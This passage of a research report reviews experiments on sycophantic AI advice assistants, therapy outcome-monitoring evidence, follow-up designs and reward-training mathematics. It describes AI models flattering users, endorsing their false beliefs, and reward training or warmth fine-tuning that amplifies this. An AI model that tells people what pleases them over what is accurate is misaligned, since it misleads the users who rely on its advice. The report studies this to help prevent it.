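Giving the assistant personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Users whose assistant had this information also reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose assistant had none. Personalisation may have made the advice fit better, though it could also make bad advice more persuasive.

### When the warmth wears off

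How much people like an assistant can also change as they get used to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user.

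After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the advantage had shrunk to four points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use for training overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run.

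Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used a relationship-seeking version reported more sadness when their conversations ended, by about six points, and this difference grew over the month. Yet four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. A developer who measures the bond between user and assistant may therefore find that it can strengthen without benefiting the person.

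The trial is less informative about agreement, because a model can be warm and personal while telling someone they are wrong, and because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss government policy instead of their own lives.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), gives another reason to follow people over time with a comparison group. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with an assistant that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information from a survey, or one that had neither. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how competent and useful people found the assistant and how close they felt to it. A company that added memory to its assistant and then saw users grow closer to it could easily credit the memory for closeness that would have developed anyway.

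### Advice that pulls people away from their first leaning

The strongest evidence against the worry about sycophancy comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them standard economics problems, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what to expect of the stock market. Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI assistant, chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

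The researchers measured whether the chat moved people with opposite leanings further apart. Suppose that, without AI, people who lean towards sharing give away £6 of £10 on average, and people who lean against it give £2. If the averages after a chat are £5 and £3, the gap has shrunk from £4 to £2, and the advice has moved people away from their first leanings. If the averages are £7 and £1, the gap has grown to £6, and the advice has moved people further the way they already leaned.

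The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats brought users' choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was statistically significant in ten of the 30 decisions, and only one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions before seeing the results, 82% expected the AI to push people further towards their initial leanings.

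Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering assistant tells people things they had not considered. On problems with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary assistant were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. The effect is small, but accuracy is a direct measure of benefit, which few of these experiments have.

The more sycophantic assistant was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning, and it moved people away from their leanings less than the ordinary assistant did. But it did not push them significantly further towards those leanings than having no chat. For decisions like these, the useful information in the advice seems to have at least balanced the flattery.

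Participants also found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that the study's ordinary assistant was about as sycophantic as the average. Newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. People rated the AI advisers much higher than the human ones, with standardised differences of about 0.9 for both trustworthiness and quality of advice. But they gave similar amounts whichever adviser they had. The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

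The experiment could still have missed a meaningful fall in generosity due to the AI, because the results are compatible with anything from about £10 less to £1 more than with no advice. About a third of the people who talked to another participant didn't believe they were talking to a human, but excluding them did not change the main results.

Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly, 20 times, how much to donate, and it answered with the full £97 every time. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The model may have been flattering people or respecting their right to decide what to do with their own money. We can't tell which from the donation, because there is no correct amount to give.

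Experiments on political opinions suggest that a chatbot's agreement may affect how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which a chatbot validated or questioned people's views on issues such as gun control, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a similar effect on self-image over three weeks of personal advice and found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

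### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each team compared.

| Study | What people discussed | Comparison | Main measures | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A quarrel | A disapproving assistant | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Straight afterwards |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal dilemmas | Neutral and challenging assistants, or none | Preference for AI advice, feeling understood, social satisfaction | Over three weeks |
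| Luettgau and colleagues | Health, career or relationships | A chat about hobbies | Following advice, well-being | Up to three weeks later |
| Kirk and colleagues | Personal or political topics | Colder versions of the same model | Liking, attachment, psychological and social health | Over four weeks |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 standard decisions | No chat | The decision itself | Straight afterwards |
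| Maier and colleagues | A donation | A human adviser, or none | The donation | Straight afterwards |

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use an assistant at all. A developer is usually choosing between two versions, both of which may be better than no advice, so the study's comparison of an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one is more relevant. The more sycophantic assistant kept people closer to where they had started. Cheng and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

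The tasks also gave the assistants different opportunities to help. A model can draw on a lot of information about investment risk, so it can teach people something new even while flattering them. Its only information about a user's quarrel with her sister comes from the user, so it has fewer facts with which to correct her. People also have more at stake in a quarrel. Someone who shouted at her sister on Saturday may badly want to hear that she was right, whereas someone who has leaned towards an investment for a minute has little reason to defend it.

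This explanation is plausible but untested. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer, so a simple division between facts and values won't explain the results. But none of the decisions in their study involved the participants' own relationships.

Results on what people prefer are easier to reconcile, because liking probably peaks at a moderate level of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues removed the validation their model normally gives, and most people chose a sycophantic version instead. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to an assistant that already flattered people a lot, and people liked it less. Kirk and colleagues found that a moderately relationship-seeking model was the most appealing, and Yu and Rau found that trust first rose and then fell as validation increased.

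If so, user ratings would discourage an assistant from becoming absurdly flattering but could still keep it more agreeable than it should be. Ratings might not even discourage absurd flattery, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew for sycophancy. The peak may also differ between a thoughtful rating at the end of an experiment and a quick click during a conversation.

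The time span matters because liking and harm can develop at different speeds. An experiment that ends after one decision cannot detect a gradual change in how satisfying people find their friends. A three-week trial can, but many other things affect people's lives in three weeks, so a small effect of the assistant is harder to distinguish from chance.

There is fairly good evidence that people don't necessarily end up better off when they get personal advice from an assistant they like more. The evidence that they end up worse off is weaker, consisting mainly of changed intentions after one conversation with an assistant at one of two extremes, and a small difference in social satisfaction. The case for rewarding assistants that challenge people is weaker still, because the only trial that followed people using a challenging assistant for weeks found no advantage in well-being.

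### What nobody has measured yet

None of these experiments tested the gentle, selective disagreement that the therapy evidence supports. Cheng and colleagues' critical assistant disapproved of everyone, and Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging assistant looked for flaws whether or not the user's reasoning was sound. So the poor ratings for constant challenge are weak evidence of how people would respond to an assistant that agreed with them when they were right.

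The experiments also did not test whether people's problems improved more with an agreeing assistant or a challenging one. If a man asked how to get his brother speaking to him again, the experiments could show how he felt about the conversation, whether he meant to apologise, and perhaps whether he said he had followed the advice. They could not show whether the brothers later started talking again, or what the brother thought of the apology.

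Most of the participants were also paid volunteers who discussed a topic because a researcher asked them to. They may behave differently from someone who turns to an assistant late at night after an argument. Luettgau and colleagues deliberately limited their study to single conversations with a general sample, partly for safety, so we can learn little from their results about people in crisis or people who talk to an assistant for hours a day. Four weeks is also a short time for judging how advice affects a marriage or a career.

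The most important gap for preference training is that no experiment has linked a person's choice between replies to what later happened to that person. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to compare three assistants and say which they preferred, but did not follow them up. They followed another group for three weeks without letting them choose. It is therefore still unknown how often people prefer the reply that would help them more.

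## Collecting judgements and following up outcomes

To find out how often people prefer the reply that helps them more, a developer needs to know which reply they prefer and how they get on afterwards. For each, the developer must decide who judges, when, and what question to ask. Therapy research is a useful guide because researchers have compared clients' reports, therapists' opinions and questionnaire results.

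### What clients keep from their therapists

Clients have the best view of their own lives, but they don't tell their therapists everything. In a 1993 study by Clara Hill and colleagues, 26 clients in long-term therapy watched a video of one of their sessions. Baumann (2014), in *Client Concealment and Disclosure of Secrets in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, reports that 65% of the clients had left something unsaid in the session, usually something negative. Only 27% of the therapists could tell whether their client had held something back and roughly what it was. The study also found that 46% of clients were keeping a secret about their lives, most often out of shame or embarrassment.

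Hill and colleagues invited 300 therapists, but only 23 took part. Those 23 may have chosen clients whose therapy was going well, so other clients could be hiding more.

Some secrets bear directly on whether the treatment is working. In two later studies that Baumann reviews, 40 of 125 clients were keeping a secret relevant to their therapy. One reason, given by nine of the 40, was that telling the secret would show how little progress they had made.

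The psychologists Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked much larger groups about lying. In their first survey, 547 clients marked which of 58 topics they had lied about to a therapist. According to Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% had told at least one lie, and 54% had lied about how bad they felt. SimplePractice, which makes software for therapists, reports that 29% had pretended to like the therapist's comments or suggestions. The same share had pretended to find therapy more effective than they did.

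The 93% sounds worse than it is, because it includes anyone who told even one small lie on any of the 58 topics. The two 29% figures matter more to a developer, since those clients would have given their therapists false evidence about the treatment. Refinery29 reports that 20% of the 798 clients in the second survey regularly lied about their real reactions to what the therapist said, or avoided giving them.

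Therapists can't easily fix this by trying harder to read their clients. In a 1992 study with trainee therapists, also in Baumann's review, clients were less satisfied with treatment when their therapist was better at guessing what they had left unsaid (*r* = −0.40). Perhaps the unhappiest clients were the easiest to read. Either way, giving people a comfortable way to say what they think seems better than training an assistant to probe for hidden complaints.

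People may be more candid with an assistant than with a therapist because they have less reason to protect its feelings. Elon University's survey found that many users had told AI things they would tell nobody else. But someone who has grown attached to an assistant may still want to give it good news. A developer could therefore ask follow-up questions on a plain form outside the conversation and tell users that the assistant will not see the answers.

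### What therapists miss

Corinne Hannan and colleagues tested how well therapists could judge whether treatment was going badly. *Presidential address* (2007), by the psychologist Michael Lambert, who took part in the research, describes the study. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees, said after each session whether they expected the client to finish treatment worse than at the start. They knew which questionnaire would be used to measure this, what counted as worse, and that about 8% of clients would probably deteriorate.

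The therapists predicted that three of 550 clients would deteriorate, and they were right about one. Forty clients deteriorated, so the therapists missed 39.

With one prediction counted per client, the therapists were right for 509 of the 550 clients. They would have been right for 510 if they had predicted that nobody would get worse. When bad outcomes are rare, a judge can be very accurate overall and still be useless for finding them. A developer who tests a judge of advice should check how many of the harmful cases it catches, as well as how often it is right.

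The therapists noticed that 16 clients were worse at a particular session than when treatment began, but did not take this as a sign that treatment might fail. Lambert points out that their predictions would have been much better if they had.

A statistical method that compared each client's questionnaire scores with the usual course of treatment flagged 77% of the deteriorating clients during the same three weeks, though it also raised many false alarms. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) report in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* that the method had flagged all the deteriorating clients by the end of treatment. The comparison favoured the statistical method because the same questionnaire was used to predict deterioration and to define it. Lambert, whose group developed the questionnaire, acknowledges this problem.

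Therapists may also overlook deterioration that has already happened. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) examined therapists' notes from 70 sessions at a university counselling centre where the client's score was reliably worse than at the start of therapy. Only 21% of the notes mentioned that the client was worse. In 41 sessions, the client's score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, more than twice the threshold for reliable change, but only 32% of the notes mentioned it.

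Some of these therapists may have noticed the change without writing it down, and the clients' scores may have reflected a bad morning that had little to do with treatment. But a note that leaves out such a large change is a poor basis for the next session.

An assistant has less chance than these therapists to learn how its advice turned out, since it may talk to the user only once. A second model reading the transcript can check whether the reply got the facts right, treated people with respect and addressed the user's goal. But it can only predict whether the advice worked, because it has no extra information about what the user did next.

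### Asking outside experts

Outside experts did not give the advice and have no reason to flatter the adviser. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 161 people to compare AI and human advice on 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post, participants saw the top-voted human comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The replies had no labels and appeared in random order.

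The participants rated each reply on six qualities, including whether it seemed effective and whether it aimed to please more than to be objective. They then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall quality and then by long-term benefit, imagining that the person followed the advice for several months.

Both AI models beat both human comments, and by a wider margin when the question was about long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equal for best overall. GPT-4o was slightly ahead for long-term benefit, but the difference could have been due to chance.

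In a second experiment, another 49 participants compared human comments and GPT-4o replies that an AI had edited, in some cases following suggestions from the first group. When asked which was best overall, they put a human comment edited without suggestions first, but when asked about long-term benefit, they put a GPT-4o reply edited in the same way first. The editing also lengthened the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317, so some participants may have been rewarding thoroughness or mere length.

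The judges described as experts were online workers who said they had jobs such as teacher, recruiter, therapist or personal trainer, and Kumar and colleagues concede that they may not technically be experts. More importantly, nobody followed the advice. The participants only imagined its effects over several months, and the therapists in Hannan's study were poor at this kind of forecast even for clients they had met. The experiments show that asking about the future can change people's preferences, but not whether the new preferences are better predictions.

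### One quarrel, three rankings

Suppose a woman called Leila tells an assistant that her sister announced at a family dinner that Leila had lost her job. Leila had told her in confidence. She says she is finished with her sister and asks for support in cutting her off. One possible reply agrees:

"You're right to protect yourself. She humiliated you in front of everyone, and you don't owe her another chance. You could write: 'After Saturday I don't want you in my life. Please don't contact me again.'"

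Another possible reply slows things down:

"That was your news to tell, and I can see why you're furious. You don't have to speak to her this week. Has she done this kind of thing before? If you want some distance while you think, you could write: 'I'm very hurt that you told everyone about my job. I need some time before we talk.' If you've already made up your mind, I'll help you say so."

The table shows how three judgements of these replies might come out. All the rankings are invented.

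| Who judges, and when | Question | Preferred reply | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila, straight away | Which reply do you prefer? | Agreeing | Her choice |
| Leila, a month later | Which reply would have served you better? | Slower | Her choice, the message she sent, and how things now stand with her sister |
| A trained judge who has read only the conversation | Which reply is more likely to help her with what she wants? | Slower | The choice, the reason for it, and how sure the judge is |

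Leila's first choice is good evidence of what felt supportive that evening. In this version, she sends the agreeing message, her sister doesn't answer, and by the end of the month Leila misses her and wishes she had waited. The trained judge prefers the slower reply because the agreeing one assumes that a single betrayal justifies a permanent break.

Delayed judgements don't always favour the cautious reply, and the later rankings could easily have gone the other way. If the sister had been spreading Leila's secrets for 20 years, a quiet month might have convinced Leila that the agreeing reply was what she needed. The judge, who knew only about the dinner, would then have been wrong.

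Even a month later, Leila knows what happened after only one of the two replies, so she has to guess how the other would have turned out. Her report of what she did and how she feels now depends less on guesswork, so the developer should keep it separate from her ranking of the replies.

Mixing the three kinds of record would also hide most of what they show, because immediate choices are easier to collect than follow-ups and would outnumber them. Suppose 1,000 users in similar quarrels choose straight away, and 700 prefer the agreeing reply. The developer follows up only 50 of these users and pays judges to read 50 of the conversations. In each group of 50, 35 comparisons favour the slower reply. In the combined data, the agreeing reply still wins 730 of 1,100 comparisons, or 66%. A reward model trained on this data would learn to score the agreeing reply higher, although both smaller groups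 clearly favoured the slower one. Developers should therefore record who made each judgement, when they made it, and what question they were asked.

Developers should also have more than one judge read some of the same conversations. If two trained judges often disagree about replies like these, their rankings probably depend on their own views of family loyalty as much as on the guidelines.

### How therapists monitor progress

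Therapists can correct some of their misjudgements with routine outcome monitoring, which means measuring clients' progress throughout treatment and acting on the results. Lambert describes one of the most widely studied systems.

Before each session, the client spends five to ten minutes answering 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, work or study, and quality of life. A computer adds up the answers and compares the total with the score expected at that point for someone with a similar starting score. Researchers worked out the expected scores by dividing the records of 11,492 patients into 50 groups by starting score and calculating how patients in each group usually changed from session to session.

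The therapist sees a green message if the client is doing about as well as expected, a yellow warning if the client's score is worse than about 85% of similar clients' scores at that stage, and a red warning if it is worse than about 90%. For example, suppose a man starts at 80, on a scale where higher scores mean more distress. Before his fourth session he scores 95, when similar clients usually score about 74. The therapist would see a red warning, even if the man had told her he was fine.

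The alert indicates only that something may be wrong, so the therapist then needs to find out what it is. Some systems add clinical support tools, which are extra questionnaires and a decision tree. The questionnaires might show that the man sees no point in the exercises he does at home, in which case she could explain them better or try something else. If they show that he has lost trust in her, she would need to deal with that first.

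Most alerts are false alarms. Lambert reports that the system typically flags 88% of patients who go on to deteriorate, but only about a fifth of the patients it flags deteriorate. If 80 of 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, it would flag about 70 of them, along with roughly 280 others. This many false alarms may be acceptable if an alert leads to a short conversation about how treatment is going. But an alert would be a bad reason to interrupt someone's treatment or, in an assistant, to lock a user out.

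### Whether monitoring improves outcomes

In five early studies by Lambert's group, flagged patients did better when their therapists received the warnings, with standardised differences between 0.34 and 0.92. Among flagged patients, 20% ended treatment worse off when their therapists got no warning, compared with 8% when their therapists got both warnings and support tools.

Later research found much smaller benefits. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients in a multilevel meta-analysis, which allows for several results coming from the same study. Symptoms improved slightly more with feedback than without it, with a standardised difference of 0.15 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.20). This means that a randomly chosen patient who received feedback would do better than one who did not about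 54% of the time.

For patients who were not progressing as expected, the difference was 0.17, hardly larger than the overall figure. Giving therapists only raw scores made almost no difference to these patients (0.04), giving them a comparison with the expected course helped a little more (0.12), and giving them support tools helped most (0.36). This makes sense because a therapist who learns that a patient is struggling may still not know what to change. But only six studies of these patients used support tools, and those studies may have differed from the others in other ways.

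About 21% of patients in the feedback groups dropped out, compared with 24.5% of the others. The dropouts include people who left the study but stayed in treatment, so some of the gap may reflect greater interest in the study among patients in the feedback groups. With feedback, 4.6% of patients deteriorated, compared with 5.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The difference was 0.19 when studies judged success by the questionnaire that had also supplied the feedback, but only 0.08 (plausible range zero to 0.17) when they used a separate measure. Therapists may have concentrated on the problems in the questionnaire, or patients may have given kinder answers on a form they knew the therapist would read. In some studies, patients filled in a very short form with the therapist in the room, and that form showed more than twice the benefit of other measures in the same studies.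 A developer that uses one follow-up question to improve an assistant should use a different measure to test whether the assistant has improved.

The meta-analysis has other limits. All the non-randomised studies and 31% of the randomised trials had a high risk of bias. Results varied a lot between studies, and de Jong and colleagues tested so many possible explanations for this that some of the patterns they found are probably due to chance. Only four studies followed patients after treatment, which is too few to tell whether the benefit lasted.

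*Effects of Routine Feedback to Clinicians on Mental Health Outcomes of Youths* (2011), by Leonard Bickman and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such a system among busy clinicians treating 340 people aged 11 to 18 at home. At 13 sites, clinicians could see a report on each young person every week. At the other 15, they received one only every 90 days, by which time many of the young people had finished treatment.

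The young people, their carers and their clinicians all rated symptoms, and the weekly group improved faster on all three sets of ratings, with standardised differences of 0.18, 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. This agreement matters because the three kinds of raters often disagreed about how an individual young person was doing, so they weren't just repeating one another. However, the clinicians knew whether they were getting weekly reports, which could have affected their ratings.

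A third of the clinicians in the weekly group never opened a report, and half the reports took nine days or more to arrive. Young people whose clinicians read more reports improved more, but good clinicians may also be more likely to read reports. The trial also lost 21 of its 49 sites after randomly assigning them. The remaining groups looked similar, apart from race, but could have differed in ways nobody measured.

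### A follow-up procedure for an assistant

A developer can adapt this method even though most users do not come back every week. It should first ask users for consent, telling them what questions it will ask, when, and who will see the answers. Refusing should not affect the service. An ethics board waived informed consent in Bickman's trial, but that is a poor precedent for a company that wants to contact people about their private lives and could ask them first.

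The developer should ask users to take part in the research before they see any advice. If it asked afterwards, people who liked the reply might be more likely to agree, and the two versions of the assistant would then have different kinds of volunteers. Someone who seems to be in immediate danger should get help instead of an invitation.

Next, the user fills in a short baseline form. She states her goal there rather than to the assistant, so that neither version of the assistant can steer her towards an easier one. Leila might write, "I don't want her to be able to hurt me like that again." She rates how close she is to this on a scale from 0 to 10, then records how distressed she is and what she expects to happen if she cuts her sister off.

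The developer then randomly assigns her to one of two versions of the assistant, both of which must already meet its safety standards. She should stay with that version until the follow-up, because if she got the agreeing reply on Saturday and the slower one on Sunday, nobody could tell which had affected her.

A month later, Leila sees her goal on the form and rates it again. She also reports whether she and her sister have been in touch, and whether anything has got worse because of what she did. She answers questions about the advice last, so that her opinion of it influences her other answers less. A month suits a family quarrel, but for other problems the delay should depend on how soon the user will know the result.

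If Leila says things are worse, the developer should offer her more help, as a therapist would after an alert. When it compares the versions, it should use the answers she gave before that help.

The comparison should include everyone who answers, whether or not they took the advice. Leaving out people who ignored it would make a version look good if it gave advice that only the most determined users could follow. Developers would also need answers from about 700 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.15. If only 40% reply, they would need to recruit 1,750 for each.

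This procedure can show which reply led to better results on average among people like Leila, though it still can't show what Leila herself would have done after the other reply. A separate group of similar users could read both replies and say which they prefer, without acting on either. The developer could then compare the two groups' results across many kinds of problem to learn where the preferred reply is also the more helpful one.

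### When the wrong people answer

Missing answers can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 users to a version that agrees with them and 1,000 to one that gives slower, more questioning replies. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Agreeing version | Questioning version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Better off after a month | 500 | 600 |
| Better off, and replied | 300 | 240 |
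| Not better off, and replied | 100 | 160 |
| Better off, as a share of replies | 75% | 60% |

The questioning version helped more people, but the agreeing version looks much better in the replies. This is because, among users of the agreeing version, 60% of those it helped replied, compared with only 20% of the rest. With the questioning version, 40% of both groups replied. Perhaps people who had sent an angry message on the agreeing version's advice were too embarrassed to talk about it.

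The overall response rate gives no warning, because it is 40% for both versions. In general, if *p* is the true share of users who are better off, and *a* and *b* are the response rates of those who are and are not better off, then:

Share seen in the replies = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The replies give the true share only if *a* and *b* are equal, and these two may well differ. *Deterioration in mental health*, which draws on patients' own accounts, describes hiding symptoms and distress from others as part of getting worse, so people for whom advice went badly could be the least likely to answer.

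The agreeing version helped at least 300 of its 1,000 users, and as many as 900 if all 600 who did not reply were better off. The questioning version helped between 240 and 840. These ranges overlap so much that we cannot tell from the replies which version is better.

With a 95% response rate, missing replies leave much less uncertainty. If 60% of the people who replied about one version were better off, and 50% for the other, the first version would still be ahead even if everyone who didn't reply had done badly with the first and well with the second. Luettgau and colleagues got about this response rate in their UK trial, but their volunteers were paid. Ordinary users are likely to reply less often.

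Short forms, reminders and a small payment would help. A developer could also randomly pick 100 people who did not reply from each version and try hard to reach them by phone or post. In the example, it would find that about 33 of the 100 from the agreeing version were better off, compared with about 60 from the questioning version. Applying those shares to everyone who had not replied gives totals of about 500 and 600, which are the true figures. This works only if nearly all of the 200 people answer, so it is better to try hard to reach a few people than to send thousands another email.

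### Recovery, hindsight and privacy

Many people will feel better after a month whatever the assistant said. In the monitoring studies Lambert reports, therapy patients had worsened by about ten points, on average, by the time the system flagged them. Those whose therapists received no warning regained most of that loss anyway. Someone who saw only the patients whose therapists were warned would have credited the warning with too much of the recovery.

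Random assignment solves most of this problem, because similar numbers of people in each group should recover on their own. The developer should then compare the two groups. Looking only at how much one group improved would have made Fort Bragg look like a success.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that we could have predicted it. Leila may decide that the agreeing reply was obviously reckless if her sister never speaks to her again, but brave if her sister apologises. The prediction Leila wrote at the start lets the developer check what she expected instead of relying on her memory.

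Good advice can also turn out badly. A user might follow sensible advice to take a better job, then lose it when the company fails. A trained judge who does not know the outcome can assess whether the advice was reasonable given what the assistant knew. Judges who see the outcome first will have hindsight bias too. The average outcome for many users shows whether advice of that kind tends to work.

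Following people up also requires keeping information that many would not want anyone else to see. In Bickman's trial, the researchers received treatment dates but no other personal identifiers. A developer could store contact details apart from the answers, and delete both on a date announced to users in advance. Someone should also remove identifying details from the text before analysts see it, because a goal such as "stop my sister telling people at St Mark's that I was fired" can identify a user even without their name. Developers should ask for permission to send a follow-up question separately from permission to train a model on the answer.

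A follow-up notification that reads "Did you leave your husband?" could put a woman in danger if he picks up her phone. The developer should tell users only that a form is ready, and let them choose where the notification goes or cancel it. If a user seems afraid of someone at home, the developer should not send one unless the user has said how to contact them safely.

Leila can agree to all this, but her sister can't, because she doesn't know about it. The developer can ask Leila whether she and her sister are back in touch without asking what her sister said or storing her sister's name. That leaves out the sister's side, so a version that helped its users by making their relatives miserable could still score well. To catch this, trained judges could check a sample of the original conversations for unfairness to people who were not there.

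## Building the reward and testing the trained model

A developer who has collected ratings, judges' scores and follow-up answers must combine them into a single reward for training. How much the trained model helps people depends on how closely that reward correlates with benefit, and on what else it correlates with.

### What choosing by ratings can gain

Suppose an assistant writes *n* replies to a message and sends the one with the highest rating. Engineers call this best-of-*n* selection. It is simpler than reinforcement learning but has a similar effect, because both make highly rated kinds of reply more common. If ratings and benefit both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, then:

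Expected gain in benefit = *r* × expected highest of *n* standard normal draws

A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the gain is in standard deviations of benefit.

| Replies to choose from | Gain with a perfect measure | Gain with *r* = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.70 |

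With 16 replies and *r* = 0.28, the gain is 0.49 standard deviations. This is useful, but a perfect measure would give a slightly larger gain with only two replies.

The 0.28 is the correlation between the working alliance and outcome in therapy. It is only an illustration, because it comes from differences between patients. The correlation across alternative replies to the same person could be lower, or even negative.

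### When a higher rating means less benefit

A negative correlation can arise even if raters value helpful advice. Suppose that replies vary in how helpful they are (*H*) and how pleasing they are (*S*), that the two are independent, and that each has a standard deviation of 1. Raters reward both, but pleasing people does them some harm, perhaps by making a bad plan feel settled:

Rating = *aH* + *bS*

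Benefit = *H* − *cS*

Choosing the highest-rated reply raises *H* and *S* in the ratio *a* to *b*, so benefit changes in proportion to *a* − *bc* and falls when *c* is greater than *a*/*b*.

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, raters care twice as much about being pleased as about being helped, and the threshold for *c* is 0.5. The best-rated of 16 replies is then 0.79 standard deviations more helpful than average and 1.58 more pleasing. With *c* = 0.3, benefit rises by 0.79 − 0.3 × 1.58, or about 0.32. With *c* = 0.6, benefit falls by about 0.16, although the chosen reply is still more helpful than average. Choosing from 100 replies would increase that loss to 0.22.

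A developer can also penalize pleasing replies too heavily. If such replies do people a little good, so that *c* is −0.3, a reward of *H* − 4*S* would also lower benefit, because it gives up too much comfort for each bit of extra help. The experiments with AI users do not give a value for *c*, which probably varies with the kind of problem.

### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from an idealised version of the training, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to:

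Old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

Here *β* measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose that before training, a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that every endorsement earns one point more than every correction. The trained model endorses the belief about 40% of the time with *β* = 1 and about 65% with *β* = 2. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with *β* = 1. A model that already corrects a belief reliably therefore needs a much stronger push before it endorses that belief often.

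In practice, replies of the same kind earn different rewards. Under weak optimization, endorsing replies become more common if they earn more than corrections on average. Under strong optimization, a few endorsing replies with very high rewards can make endorsement more common even if corrections earn more on average, so a developer who checks only average rewards could miss the problem.

The difference in reward between an endorsing reply and a correcting one comes from raters' comparisons of the two, and strong preferences count for more than slight ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the endorsing reply in each of nine comparisons, but 99% prefer the correcting reply in a tenth. The reward will then favour correction on average. Data that cover both sides of an issue can still train a model to agree with the user, because raters may favour whichever side the user took.

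Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-*n* selection made sycophantic endorsement more common as *n* grew, while selection with the same reward model made it less common on the rest.

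They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop endorsement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example above, a one-point penalty would keep the rate at 20%. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), whom they cite, did find that subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* selection.

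For personal advice, the main difficulty is detecting what to penalise. A detector can check the capital of France, but it usually can't check whether a user's sister meant to be cruel. Training against an unreliable detector also teaches the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a view through what it leaves out.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

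Developers can increase unwarranted agreement without using ratings, by training a model to be warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, a separate study from the three-week trial of agreeing and challenging assistants, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewrites.

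The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Yet, except for one small model, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably not have noticed the problem.

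Three of the models were also trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the extra training itself probably didn't cause the warm models' higher error rates. The warm replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference.

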